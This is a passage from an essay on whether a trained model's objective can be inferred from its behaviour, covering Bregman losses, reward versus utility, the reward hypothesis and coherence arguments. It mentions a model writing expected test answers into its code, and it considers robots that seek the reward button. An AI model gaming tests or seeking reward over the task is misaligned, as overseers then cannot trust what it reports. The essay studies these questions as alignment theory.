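| Squared error | y = 2.5x − 5/6 + m/3 | 1/3 |
| Error to the power 1.5 | y = 2.5x − 1/2 + m/5 | 1/5 |
| Absolute error | y = 2.5x | 0 |

When m = 2.5, the three points lie on a line and all three procedures return it, so an observer can't tell them apart from that dataset. If the middle point is at any other height, the procedures return different lines. An observer who can choose the datasets can learn a good deal about a procedure's objective, much as an economist can learn about a customer's preferences by offering many menus. An observer who can also inspect the procedure's intermediate calculations will find scores for candidate lines that it did not return.

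The fitted line has no such responses. It gives a new prediction for a new value of x, but it remains y = 2.5x − 0.5 when the dataset changes. It is evidence of at most one choice among lines, from one menu, and strictly speaking whoever fitted the line made that choice.

Different objectives can produce the same line. Statisticians who worry about outliers often use Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly once an error passes some threshold. With a threshold of 2, Huber loss gives the same line as squared error on our data, because the least-squares line has no error larger than 1. If the last point were at (2, 20) instead of (2, 5), squared error would give y = 10x − 3 and Huber loss would give y = 10x − 1. Someone who cared about outliers would want to know which objective was in use, but the difference shows up only if somebody refits the line to different data.

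The observer also needs to know the data. The line y = 2.5x − 0.5 minimises squared error for the points above, but it minimises absolute error for (0, −0.5), (1, 1) and (2, 4.5), where it passes through the two outer points. An observer who sees only the line cannot tell which objective and data produced it. And if any utility function is allowed, one that assigns 1 to the chosen line and 0 to every other line will rationalise a single choice, however bad the line is.

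A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that the claim was only that the policy is optimal, which can be true even if the policy never chose anything. That seems right. But then we knew the objective beforehand, because we did the fitting, and the finished line gives no independent evidence of it. An observer could have inferred squared error only from the behaviour of the fitting procedure, which ends once the line is fitted.

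### Optimal among lines

Another way to find choices in a line is to treat each value of x as an occasion for picking a prediction. The line then has as many choices as there are inputs, and it looks much worse.

The line predicts −0.5 at x = 0, 2 at x = 1 and 4.5 at x = 2, while the data values are 0, 1 and 5. If the menu on each occasion is every possible number, then a better option was available all three times, because predicting the data value would have given zero squared error. The curve y = 1.5x² − 0.5x makes those better predictions, since it passes through all three points.

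The least-squares line is optimal only among lines, and on a line any two of the three predictions determine the third. Whether squared error rationalises the behaviour therefore depends on whether we describe it as choosing one line or as choosing a series of numbers. The same difficulty arose with the person who kept paying to change ice cream flavours.

We naturally treat the restriction to lines as a limit on ability, just as we don't say that a chess player has strange goals because she missed a move that would have taken her a week to find. To make that allowance, we need to know what the limits were. Someone who sees only the predictions, and doesn't know that they had to lie on a line, could equally conclude that the predictor is bad at minimising squared error or that it was fitting different data. The problem is harder with a trained network, because nobody has a usable description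 of the functions available to it.

### Inferring a loss from reported means

Statisticians have studied a more favourable case, in which someone makes many predictions and we know what they believed each time. We can get to this case from the three-point example by placing all the points at just two values of x, with several stacked above each. A line can have any height at two values of x, so the restriction to lines no longer matters, and the fitter in effect picks one number for each stack. For a stack with heights 1, 1 and 4, minimising squared error gives the mean, 2, and minimising absolute error gives the median, 1.

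A forecaster who thinks Y will be 1 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3 faces the same problem if asked for a single number. The table shows the expected loss of three possible forecasts under squared error, absolute error, and y log(y/x) − y + x, a loss that suits positive quantities. In this formula, x is now the forecast and y is the outcome.

| Forecast x | Squared error | y log(y/x) − y + x | Absolute error |
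|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 1.67 |

Squared error and the logarithmic loss both favour 2, and no forecast outside the table does better on either. Absolute error favours 1. So if we know the forecaster's probabilities, a forecast of 2 is evidence against absolute error but doesn't help us decide between the other two losses.

The same belief can lead to very different forecasts, depending on how errors are scored. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated the daily value of a volatile asset. If the mean on a given day is σ², a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly should report σ² under squared error, 0.455σ² under absolute error and 2.366σ² under relative error (the size of the error divided by the forecast). Over 100,000 simulated days, a pessimist who reported 0.05 every day had a slightly lower mean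 absolute error than a statistician who reported the true mean (0.96 compared with 0.97), so absolute error is not a neutral measure of skill.

The general result goes back to Leonard Savage, who in 1971 asked which losses make the mean the best forecast. The answer is the family now named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. A Bregman loss has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, meaning one whose graph never lies below any of its tangents, and φ′ is its slope. To picture the formula, draw the graph of φ and its tangent at the forecast x. The loss is the height of the graph above that tangent at the outcome y. If φ(y) = y², the formula gives (y − x)², the squared error. If φ(y) = y log y, it gives the logarithmic loss in the table.

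Gneiting's version of the theorem assumes that the loss is never negative, is zero when the forecast is exactly right, and varies continuously with the forecast. It also assumes that the loss's derivative with respect to the forecast exists and is continuous wherever the forecast and the outcome differ. When the possible outcomes form an interval of numbers, the mean is an optimal forecast for every distribution confined to a closed, bounded part of that interval if and only if the loss is a Bregman loss. If φ is strictly convex, so that its graph touches each tangent only once, the mean is the only optimal forecast for every distribution for which the mean and the expected value of φ(Y) are finite.

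It is easy to show that Bregman losses favour the mean. Let m be the mean of Y. The expected loss of forecasting x, minus the expected loss of forecasting m, works out as

φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x).

This is the Bregman loss again, with m in place of the outcome. It is the height of the graph above a tangent, so it can't be negative, and it is zero when x = m.

The other direction does the work of recovering a loss from behaviour, and the economist Kent Osband found the standard way of deriving it. Consider someone who thinks Y will be either a or b, with a below b, and who always reports the mean. By adjusting the probabilities, we can put the mean at any x between the two. At the best forecast, a tiny change in x makes no difference to the expected loss, so the gain if a happens must balance the loss if b happens. Write S′(x, y) for the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast x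 increases. The balance then requires

S′(x, a) / (x − a) = S′(x, b) / (x − b).

This has to hold for every a below x and every b above it, so the ratio can depend only on x, and we can write it as h(x). Then S′(x, y) = h(x)(x − y), and integrating from y to x gives a Bregman loss whose φ has second derivative h. Squared error has h(x) = 2. The logarithmic loss has h(x) = 1/x, so a given small miss produces a larger loss when the forecast is low.

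In *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005) showed that the mean is also optimal when predicting from an input. For every Bregman loss, the best prediction of Y from an observation is the mean of Y given that observation. They also proved that, under mild conditions, only Bregman losses make the mean optimal for every random variable.

### What the forecasts leave undetermined

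Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves two numbers free in a utility function, its unit and its zero. Here an entire convex function φ is free. Adding a straight line to φ doesn't change the loss, because the line cancels out of the formula, but any other change to φ gives a different loss. Gneiting notes that multiplying a loss by a positive constant or adding any function of the outcome alone also leaves the best forecast unchanged. The constant corresponds to the choice of unit. Adding a function of the outcome allows more freedom than choosing a single zero, and this is possible because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

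The theorems differ in how much behaviour they assume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a complete ranking of lotteries, including ones that nobody would choose if a better one were available. A forecaster who is free to report any number reveals only their top choice. In the table above, forecasts of 1 and 3 have the same expected loss under squared error, while 3 has the lower expected loss under the logarithmic loss. A forecaster who always reports 2 never has to rank 1 against 3.

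Restricting the allowed reports can make the two forecasters disagree. Suppose each must report either 1 or 4, the only two possible outcomes, and let p be the probability of 4. Under squared error, the best report is 4 whenever p is above 0.5. Under the logarithmic loss, it is 4 whenever p is above about 0.39, because the loss is 2.55 for reporting 1 when the outcome is 4, but 1.61 for the opposite mistake. At p = 0.45, the forecaster minimising squared error therefore reports 1, while the one minimising logarithmic loss reports 4.

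Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, proved that this always works for Bregman losses with a smooth, strictly convex φ. If forecasts must come from the values that can occur, and the observer can vary the distribution widely enough, any two such losses give different forecasts for some distribution unless one is a multiple of the other. Their example is a financial analyst who has to say buy, hold or sell instead of naming a number. The result doesn't extend to losses that favour the median, such as absolute error and the absolute difference between logarithms. These two lead to the same forecasts even under this restriction, because a median is always among the values that can occur.

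When forecasts are unrestricted, the remaining ambiguity is slight in one respect. Lieli and colleagues showed that, among smooth convex losses on a bounded interval, those that share their best forecasts with a given loss form a vanishingly small subset, in a precise mathematical sense, so observing the forecasts rules out almost all the others. If we also assume that the loss depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome, Savage's work implies that only squared error remains, up to a multiplying constant. But without that assumption, the remaining losses can still differ in ways that matter. Economists had developed a method for estimating how a forecaster weighs forecasts that are too high against ones that are too low. Lieli and colleagues re-examined its application to budget forecasts and found that the estimate gave no information about the shape of the loss unless one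 already trusted the formula the method assumed.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the observer knows what the forecaster believes. If a forecaster in our example reports 3, we could explain this by squared error and a belief that 4 has probability 2/3, which makes the mean 3. Or we could keep the probability at 1/3 and suppose that the loss is y(x − y)², which weights each squared error by the outcome y. The best forecast under this loss is also 3. Savage's earlier theorem had a similar loophole, since changes to the probabilities could cancel changes to the utilities.

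The other assumption is that the forecaster reports the mean for a rich class of distributions. One distribution is not enough, and many may not be either if they are all of the same kind. For example, the mean and median of a symmetric distribution coincide, so someone who only forecasts symmetric quantities will report the same numbers whether they care about squared error, absolute error or a mixture of the two.

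### Can a finished model meet the conditions?

The three-point line can't be optimal under any loss of the kind in the theorem. There is a single data value at each x, so the observed distribution there gives that value probability 1. A forecaster minimizing any such loss would report that value, but the line predicts a different one.

A flexible network with plenty of data is a better candidate. Suppose the distribution of possible outputs varies widely from input to input, and the trained network returns the mean of each distribution. We can then regard the network as a forecaster who has dealt with many different distributions, even though its parameters no longer change. This approach has the most mathematical support of any way to infer a loss from a finished model's behaviour. It also answers the objection that the model represents a single choice from a single menu, because the network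 now makes a separate choice for each input.

The observer can still learn only a limited amount. The network's beliefs aren't stated separately, so the observer has to use the frequencies in the data instead. If the network's outputs then differ from the mean for some inputs, the observer can't tell from them whether the network has a different loss, different "beliefs" or too few parameters. If the outputs always equal the mean, the observer can infer that the loss belongs to the Bregman family, but not which member the engineers used.

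This applies to cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers and language models. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, notes that it is a special case of the Bregman family. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability of yes. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) points out that squared error (here called the Brier score) and the log likelihood are both ways to evaluate such probabilities. A model that reported the true probability every time would be optimal for both, so nobody could tell from its answers which one had been used to train it.

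Passing the observer's test may not show that a system has an objective. A clerk could compile a table of averages by hand, one for each input, and it would pass the same test as the network. We would not normally say that the table has an objective, even though its entries minimise expected squared error. The theorem tightly links reporting means to being optimal for a Bregman loss, and it holds for tables, networks and people alike.

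### Why Bregman losses can disagree about a line

The mean is the best prediction under every Bregman loss, and the best line is also the same under every Bregman loss if the means themselves lie on a line. Patton (2019) proved in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that if some setting of a model's parameters gives the true mean for every input, then minimising the expected value of any Bregman loss leads to that setting. If no setting does, the best parameters may depend on which loss is used.

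This is because, at each input, predicting something other than the mean adds an expected loss equal to the Bregman loss between the prediction and the mean. A line that passes through the mean at every input has no excess loss, so no predictor can have a lower expected loss under any Bregman loss. When the means lie on a curve, every line misses some of them, and the best line depends on how much loss each miss adds. The function h(x) from Osband's argument weights these misses. It is constant for squared error, but for the logarithmic loss it falls as the prediction rises, so misses at low predictions count for more.

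Our three points show the effect. The logarithmic loss requires predictions that are not negative, and the least-squares line predicts −0.5 at x = 0, so let us consider only lines that stay at or above zero at all three points. Both losses then favour a line through the origin, y = sx, which fits the first point perfectly. Its errors at the other two points are 1 − s and 5 − 2s. For squared error, the best slope satisfies

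(s − 1) + 2(2s − 5) = 0,

which gives s = 2.2. (The second error is multiplied by 2 because a change in slope moves the line twice as far at x = 2.) For the logarithmic loss, we divide each error by the prediction at that point:

(s − 1)/s + 2(2s − 5)/(2s) = 0,

which gives s = 2. The prediction at x = 1 is the lower of the two, so the logarithmic loss puts relatively more weight on the miss there and accepts a larger one at x = 2. Someone who knew the data and the menu could tell the two losses apart from the slope alone.

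Patton works through a case with a continuous input. The truth is Y = X² plus random noise, where X has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², but the forecaster fits a straight line. He uses a family of Bregman losses with a parameter a, for which h(x) = 2e^(ax). As a approaches zero, this becomes squared error. When a is positive, misses at high predictions cost more, and when it is negative, misses at low predictions do. The best line has

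slope 2μ / (1 − 2aσ²) and intercept σ² − μ² / (1 − 2aσ²)².

With μ and σ² both equal to 1, squared error gives y = 2x. Setting a = −0.5 gives the flatter line y = x + 0.75, which follows the parabola better on the left, and a = 0.25 gives y = 4x − 3, which follows it better on the right. When μ = 0, however, the distribution of X is symmetric about the bottom of the parabola, and every loss in the family for which the problem has a solution gives the same flat line.

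Limited models carry more information than perfect ones about which Bregman loss they were trained on, because they can reduce some errors only by increasing others, and the loss determines the best balance. But inferring the objective from this information requires knowing which models were possible, what data the model was fitted to, and that training reached the minimum.

The same sensitivity affects choices between finished models. Patton showed that two forecasters rank in the same order under every Bregman loss if their models are correctly specified, their parameters contain no estimation error, and one has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the order may depend on the loss. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, likewise treat dependence on the loss as the general case and look for special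 conditions under which one predictor beats another under every Bregman loss.

Patton found ranking reversals in real forecasts of American inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those of a panel of professional forecasters, which beat those of the consumers in a University of Michigan survey. When he switched to Bregman losses that penalise errors in one direction more heavily, the rankings changed. A person's choice among these imperfect forecasts therefore reveals something about their loss that would stay hidden if the forecasts were perfect.

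## Loss, reward and utility as different kinds of function

Step 1 of the argument treats a data-fixed loss as a utility function with the sign reversed. Both return a single number, but that alone does not justify the comparison, which depends on the inputs each function takes.

A cleaning robot passes through a kitchen and then a hall, and can't go back. In each room it can sweep or wait. It currently sweeps the kitchen with probability 0.8 and the hall with probability 0.5. Engineers could train it by imitation. They would record a person who sweeps both rooms, code sweeping as 1, and penalise the squared difference between 1 and the robot's probability of sweeping. Or they could use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for sweeping the kitchen, 1 for sweeping the hall and 0 for waiting.

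| Function | What it takes in | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on one example | a prediction and the correct output | 0.04 in the kitchen, 0.25 in the hall |
| Loss over a dataset | a dataset and a policy | 0.145 for this recording and this policy |
| Data-fixed loss | a policy | 0.145 for this policy |
| Reward | a situation and an action | 2 for sweeping the kitchen |
| Total return | a history of situations and actions | 3 for sweeping both rooms |
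| Expected return | a policy | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1 |
| Utility over outcomes | a state of the world | 3 if both rooms end up clean, say |

Reward and utility differ here, though they are easy to confuse because sweeping a room normally makes it clean. If someone else has already cleaned both rooms and the robot waits in each, its return is zero, even though a householder who wants clean rooms has what she wants.

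### Two versions of the type objection

Davis's objection concerns the loss over a dataset. Squared error favours sweeping if the recording shows a person sweeping, and waiting if it shows a person waiting. The robot could not get a goal from the formula alone, because the formula is compatible with any behaviour a recording might show. Davis thinks that once the dataset is fixed, most of the explanation comes from the data ("the model is the dataset").

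He restated this in a later comment under *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, writing that readers should think about how a model's outputs interpolate its training data. A critic in the same thread had replied that, with a suitable encoding, a point or a line could represent any algorithm, including one that minimises squared error. That is true, but the line y = 2.5x − 0.5 makes its predictions without using an encoding that turns 2.5 and −0.5 into a program.

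In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects to treating reward as a kind of utility function. During training, the reward arrives after the robot acts, and the training algorithm uses it to make some actions more likely in future. Turner therefore argues that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping the policy, and he compares it to a chisel.

An example supports him. Suppose the engineers add 5 to the reward for either action in the kitchen and subtract 5 from the reward for either action in the hall. Waiting in the kitchen now earns 5, and sweeping the hall earns −4. These numbers are absurd as a measure of how good each action is, yet every history has the same total return as before, so the same policies are best. Engineers make adjustments of this general kind, called reward shaping, to speed up learning. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity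 of Markov Reward*, distinguish reward's role in defining a task from its role in leaving "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it.

Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal above everything else. Suppose a person delivers the robot's reward by pressing a button, and the robot works this out. Training has strengthened whatever led it to notice litter and sweep it up, but has never strengthened a plan to reach the button, so Turner sees no particular reason for the robot to adopt one. His test for whether an agent values reward in this way is whether it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He says an agent could meet this test without explicitly representing reward, so the prediction is about behaviour, though the agent may never have faced this choice in training.

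Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not single out agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

*Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an earlier essay that Turner builds on, describes such a case. Engineers train an agent in mazes where the exit is always a red door, then test it in mazes with blue exits and red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the exit, blunder into walls, or navigate skilfully to the red objects. In the last case, it would seem to have a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. The essay distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Its simplest example is a bottle cap, which doesn't optimise for anything even though people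 have refined it for a purpose.

Turner also argues that reward can't be the policy's objective because the policy has no access to the reward when it chooses an action. This doesn't follow, because people pursue things they will never observe, such as being remembered after their death, and a policy could contain an estimate of the reward its actions will bring. (Turner allows for an internal objective that accurately represents the reward.) His point about the role of reward in training doesn't depend on this argument.

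Davis and Turner make different objections, although the LessWrong commenter who defended steps 1 to 4 treated them as the same. Fixing the data or the environment answers Davis's question, "squared error of what?" It doesn't answer Turner's objection, because reward still affects the policy in the same way. Another commenter in the thread gave an example that only Turner's objection covers. If a drug would bring an agent high reward but the agent never took it in training, we shouldn't particularly expect the agent to want the drug later, even if it realises that taking it would produce reward.

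### Does the loss have the right form?

The defender agreed that reward has the wrong form, but replied that engineers define a loss from the reward and follow the gradient of that loss instead. On this view, the loss has the right form because it scores whole policies.

This reply works for the robot trained by imitation, because the recording stays the same throughout training.

Reinforcement learning is harder for the reply. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter in an online course, sets out the simplest version of a common method, the policy gradient. The engineers run the current policy and record what happens. They then compute

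loss = −(1/N) Σ Rᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where N is the number of recorded actions, π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, and Rᵢ is the total return of the run in which the action occurred. They adjust the policy one step down the gradient of this loss, then throw away the data and collect more.

The gradient estimate is correct on average. Let p be the robot's probability of sweeping the kitchen and q its probability of sweeping the hall, so that its expected return is 2p + q. When q is 0.5, the average return is 2.5 for runs in which the robot sweeps the kitchen and 0.5 for runs in which it waits there. The method raises p in proportion to the difference, 2, which is also the rate at which the expected return rises with p.

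The value of the loss is another matter. Suppose the engineers have recorded a single run, in which the robot waited in the kitchen and swept the hall, for a return of 1. The loss is

−½ [log(1 − p) + log q],

or about 1.15 for the current policy. It falls to its minimum of zero if the robot always waits in the kitchen and always sweeps the hall. The expected return of that policy is 1, compared with 2.1 at the start.

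Engineers usually also subtract a baseline from each return, such as the average return of 2.1. This doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of the two actions in a room must add up to 1, and the effects of the baseline on them cancel. It does make the estimates less noisy. But our recorded run now has a weight of −1.1, so the loss becomes

0.55 [log(1 − p) + log q].

This loss has no minimum, because it falls without limit as p approaches 1 or q approaches 0. At p = 1 and q = 0, the robot would sweep only the kitchen, for a return of 2. So on this run, two losses with the same average gradient favour opposite policies, both worse than the one the robot started with.

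A larger batch would make such a misleading sample less likely, but the loss would still not measure performance. After one step, the data no longer come from the current policy, so the gradient is no longer linked to the expected return. In its chapter, OpenAI warns that driving the loss down on a single batch usually ruins a policy's performance. It concludes that the loss function "means nothing" and tells students to watch the average return instead.

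Step 1 is therefore true of the coded loss, but not in a way that helps the argument. A fixed batch gives every policy a score, but training isn't meant to find the policy with the best score on that batch. The defender can repair the step by using expected return instead. With the environment and the reward fixed, every policy has a single expected return, which the method is designed to increase. The reply to the type objection still works with this change, but the argument now depends more on step 2, which becomes the claim that training finds the policy with the highest expected return. Some algorithms have been proven to do this if the agent explores thoroughly enough, but Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

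### Algorithms that learn values

Some reinforcement-learning methods train a component that looks much more like a utility function. One of them, which Davis describes in the same post, is Q-learning. The system learns a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This number estimates the reward to expect from taking that action, including later rewards. In our robot's kitchen, the correct values are 3 for sweeping and 1 for waiting, if the robot goes on to sweep the hall in either case. The robot takes the action with the higher number, except when it occasionally explores at random. The original method kept these numbers in a table. In 2013, researchers replaced the table with a neural network and trained it to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

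Such a system chooses by comparing estimates of future reward, so it would be odd to say that reward is the wrong kind of thing to guide its choices. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern has complained that discussions of the subject treat systems like AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, as annoying exceptions. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay saying that it addresses policy gradients in the "model-free" setting, where the agent doesn't learn or use a model of how its environment will respond. That seems the right limit for his prediction. It matters less for his claim about what individual rewards mean, because a shaped reward of 5 for waiting in the kitchen is no better a guide to the designer's wishes under Q-learning than under policy gradients.

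Turner has since revised the prediction but not withdrawn it. He now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model has already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen its existing reasoning about reward. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimiser on its own, and he still denies that reward functions represent goals in realistic settings. He also doesn't count it as a counterexample when a model writes the expected answers to a programming test into its code. He argues that such a model has exploited a badly designed test, but that this doesn't show it values the reward signal.

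### From policies to states of the world

The repaired step 1 supplies a utility function over policies, but people who worry about the goals of AI systems want to know which states of the world a system would try to bring about.

A utility function over states ranks policies in a fixed environment. We work out how likely each policy is to lead to each state, then take the expected utility. But we can't recover the utility function from the ranking, because different utility functions can produce the same one. Suppose that during training only the robot cleans, and a counter on its back correctly adds up its rewards. One utility function might assign utility to acts of sweeping, another to clean rooms and a third to the reading on the counter, with the kitchen worth twice as much as the hall in each case. All three rank every policy in the same order as expected return does. Their rankings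 would differ in a house where someone else had already swept, or where the robot could reach the counter.

The fitted line is even further from having a goal of this sort. Squared error ranks lines, but the line's predictions don't cause anything, so there are no states of the world for it to prefer.

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) draws a related distinction between success metrics and target states. A success metric governs how learning changes an agent, and target states are what the agent then acts to reach. A system that stops learning at deployment goes on acting to reach its target states. People learn and act at the same time, which may be why the two notions are easy to confuse.

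### Goals that no reward expresses

We can also start with a goal and ask whether any reward captures it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward.

Abel and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. These are the standard kind in reinforcement learning. They found simple tasks that no such reward can express, and one of them fits our robot. Suppose a householder wants it to sweep exactly one room and doesn't care which. Let the rewards in the kitchen be k₁ for sweeping and k₀ for waiting, and let those in the hall be h₁ and h₀. The two acceptable histories have returns of k₁ + h₀ and k₀ + h₁. The two unacceptable ones have returns of k₁ + h₁ and k₀ + h₀. But

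(k₁ + h₀) + (k₀ + h₁) = (k₁ + h₁) + (k₀ + h₀),

so the acceptable histories can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, since it multiplies h₁ and h₀ by the same number.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. These failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

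*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states that a set of policies can be the optimal set for a Markov reward if and only if each situation has a list of permitted actions and the set contains exactly the policies that keep to those lists. No Markov reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

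Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start with preferences over histories and ask when a reward exists for them. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u on histories, and we can define each step's reward as the resulting change in u. This works for the householder who wants one clean room. The robot earns 1 in the hall for waiting if it has swept the kitchen, and for sweeping if it hasn't. But this reward isn't Markov, because it depends on what happened in the kitchen.

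For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Take any two continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The preference between them may keep its strength or weaken by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse. With this axiom, and only with it, the utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

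where r(t) is the reward for the step. The householder's preference breaks the axiom, because waiting in the hall is better after one first step and worse after the other. A designer could get round this by letting the robot's description of its situation include whether it has swept the kitchen.

That remedy doesn't work for every goal. Suppose sweeping a room makes one unit of noise, and the householder wants the highest expected return that keeps the average noise at or below one unit. She prefers sweeping only the kitchen to sweeping both rooms, because sweeping both would make two units. Now suppose each option is replaced with a coin toss between that option and doing nothing. Sweeping both rooms on heads gives an average noise of 1 and an expected return of 1.5. Sweeping only the kitchen on heads gives an expected return of 1, so she now prefers the toss for both rooms. This reversal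 violates independence, so no reward can express her goal, even one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the reward hypothesis can fail for constrained goals.

The completeness axiom also rules out some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up incomparable goals, such as those of Thornley's chooser, who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

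These theorems do not address what goals a trained system acquires. Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, who uses reward to communicate a task to a learning agent, Bob. They assume that Bob maximises reward and ask which tasks Alice can convey. Turner objects to that assumption.

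## Why every behaviour is optimal for some utility function

Every system is optimal for some utility function. Whatever a system does, we can assign utility 1 to that behaviour and 0 to every alternative, just as we did for the single choice of line. Step 4 of the argument from training to representation assumes that a system represents a utility function if its behaviour is optimal for it, so it implies that every system represents some utility function.

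For the line y = 2.5x − 0.5, this recipe gives

u(x, ŷ) = 1 if ŷ = 2.5x − 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where ŷ is the prediction at x. The line scores 1 at every x, and no other function does. The recipe works equally well for a stone. A stone that lies on a hillside all year is optimal for the utility function that assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to moving. If it rolls down in March, the observer need only assign 1 to lying still until March and then rolling.

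A defender of step 4 can fairly answer the charge that the argument is empty by replying that the claim concerned one particular utility function, the training loss with its sign reversed. Nobody designed squared error to fit this line, and most lines are not optimal for it. But step 4 sets no condition on where a utility function comes from. If optimality is enough, the line represents u just as much as it represents squared error. To say that it represents squared error and not u, we need a further condition that squared error meets and u fails.

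### Coherence without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was arguing against the view that highly capable systems will pursue goals because they will be coherent, meaning that they will maximise expected utility. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system's behaviour goal-directed.

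This doesn't conflict with the theorems, which rule out cyclic preferences. The person who kept paying to change ice cream flavours has a cycle only if the options are flavours rather than whole histories. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, any history is consistent with coherence, since the agent could rate that history above every other.

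According to the comment, Shah's argument is technically sound but misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Even if there is such a force, a push towards having some utility function differs from a push towards caring about results. Engineers may well supply the second push by training systems on tasks with measurable outcomes. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and denies only that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and related theorems are evidence that they will.

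### An environment built to fit the policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) showed in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that a complete policy is no harder to fit with a utility function than a single history, even though a single history is only a small part of what a system is disposed to do. They wanted a mathematical version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is a stance an observer may choose to take.

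In their setup, a system receives one of finitely many sensor values at each time step and produces one of finitely many actions, possibly at random. A theorist knows the system's whole policy, including its responses to inputs it will never receive, but nothing about its internal workings. The theorist then proposes a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values, together with a success signal that the system cannot see. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. The teleo-environment stands for what the system supposedly believes and wants, and it doesn't have to resemble the system's actual surroundings.

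Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. For example, if success never happens in an environment, all policies score zero and are therefore equally optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore also asked which policies can be *uniquely* optimal, and proved that these are exactly the deterministic ones, which never act at random.

The proof, in the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), constructs a world in which any departure from a given policy lowers the chance of success. At every step, this world returns a random sensor value and has a 3/4 chance of producing a success. If the system ever departs from the policy, the world changes to one called "doom", in which success never happens again. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. A system that departs on the first step has one chance to succeed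 and fails with probability 1/4, while one that departs on the third step has three chances and fails with probability 1/64. Any departure, however late or rare, leaves some risk of failure, so only the original policy is certain to succeed. The 3/4 is arbitrary, but it can't be 1, because success would then be guaranteed whatever the system did.

A policy that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal in this way. It is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is an average of theirs, and at least one of them does as well as the average. But a random policy can be uniquely optimal if those other policies aren't available. Suppose an absent-minded driver wants to take the second exit on a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed any exits. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses them all. If he turns off with probability p at each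 exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, so tossing a coin at each exit is uniquely optimal among policies that use no memory.

The fitted line is deterministic, and the theorem applies to it if we round its inputs and predictions to one decimal place and limit their range, so that there are finitely many of each. The line then behaves as though it believed that any prediction other than 2.5x − 0.5 would permanently ruin its chances. The stone behaves as though it believed the same about moving, if we count moving as one of its possible actions.

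McGregor and colleagues allow such descriptions but suspect that they will "rarely if ever be fruitful" for real agents. They call their theorem a representation result only in a loose sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique once a unit and a zero point are chosen, whereas very different teleo-environments can fit the same policy. Even if a policy is the only optimal one for a given goal, the policy alone doesn't determine that goal.

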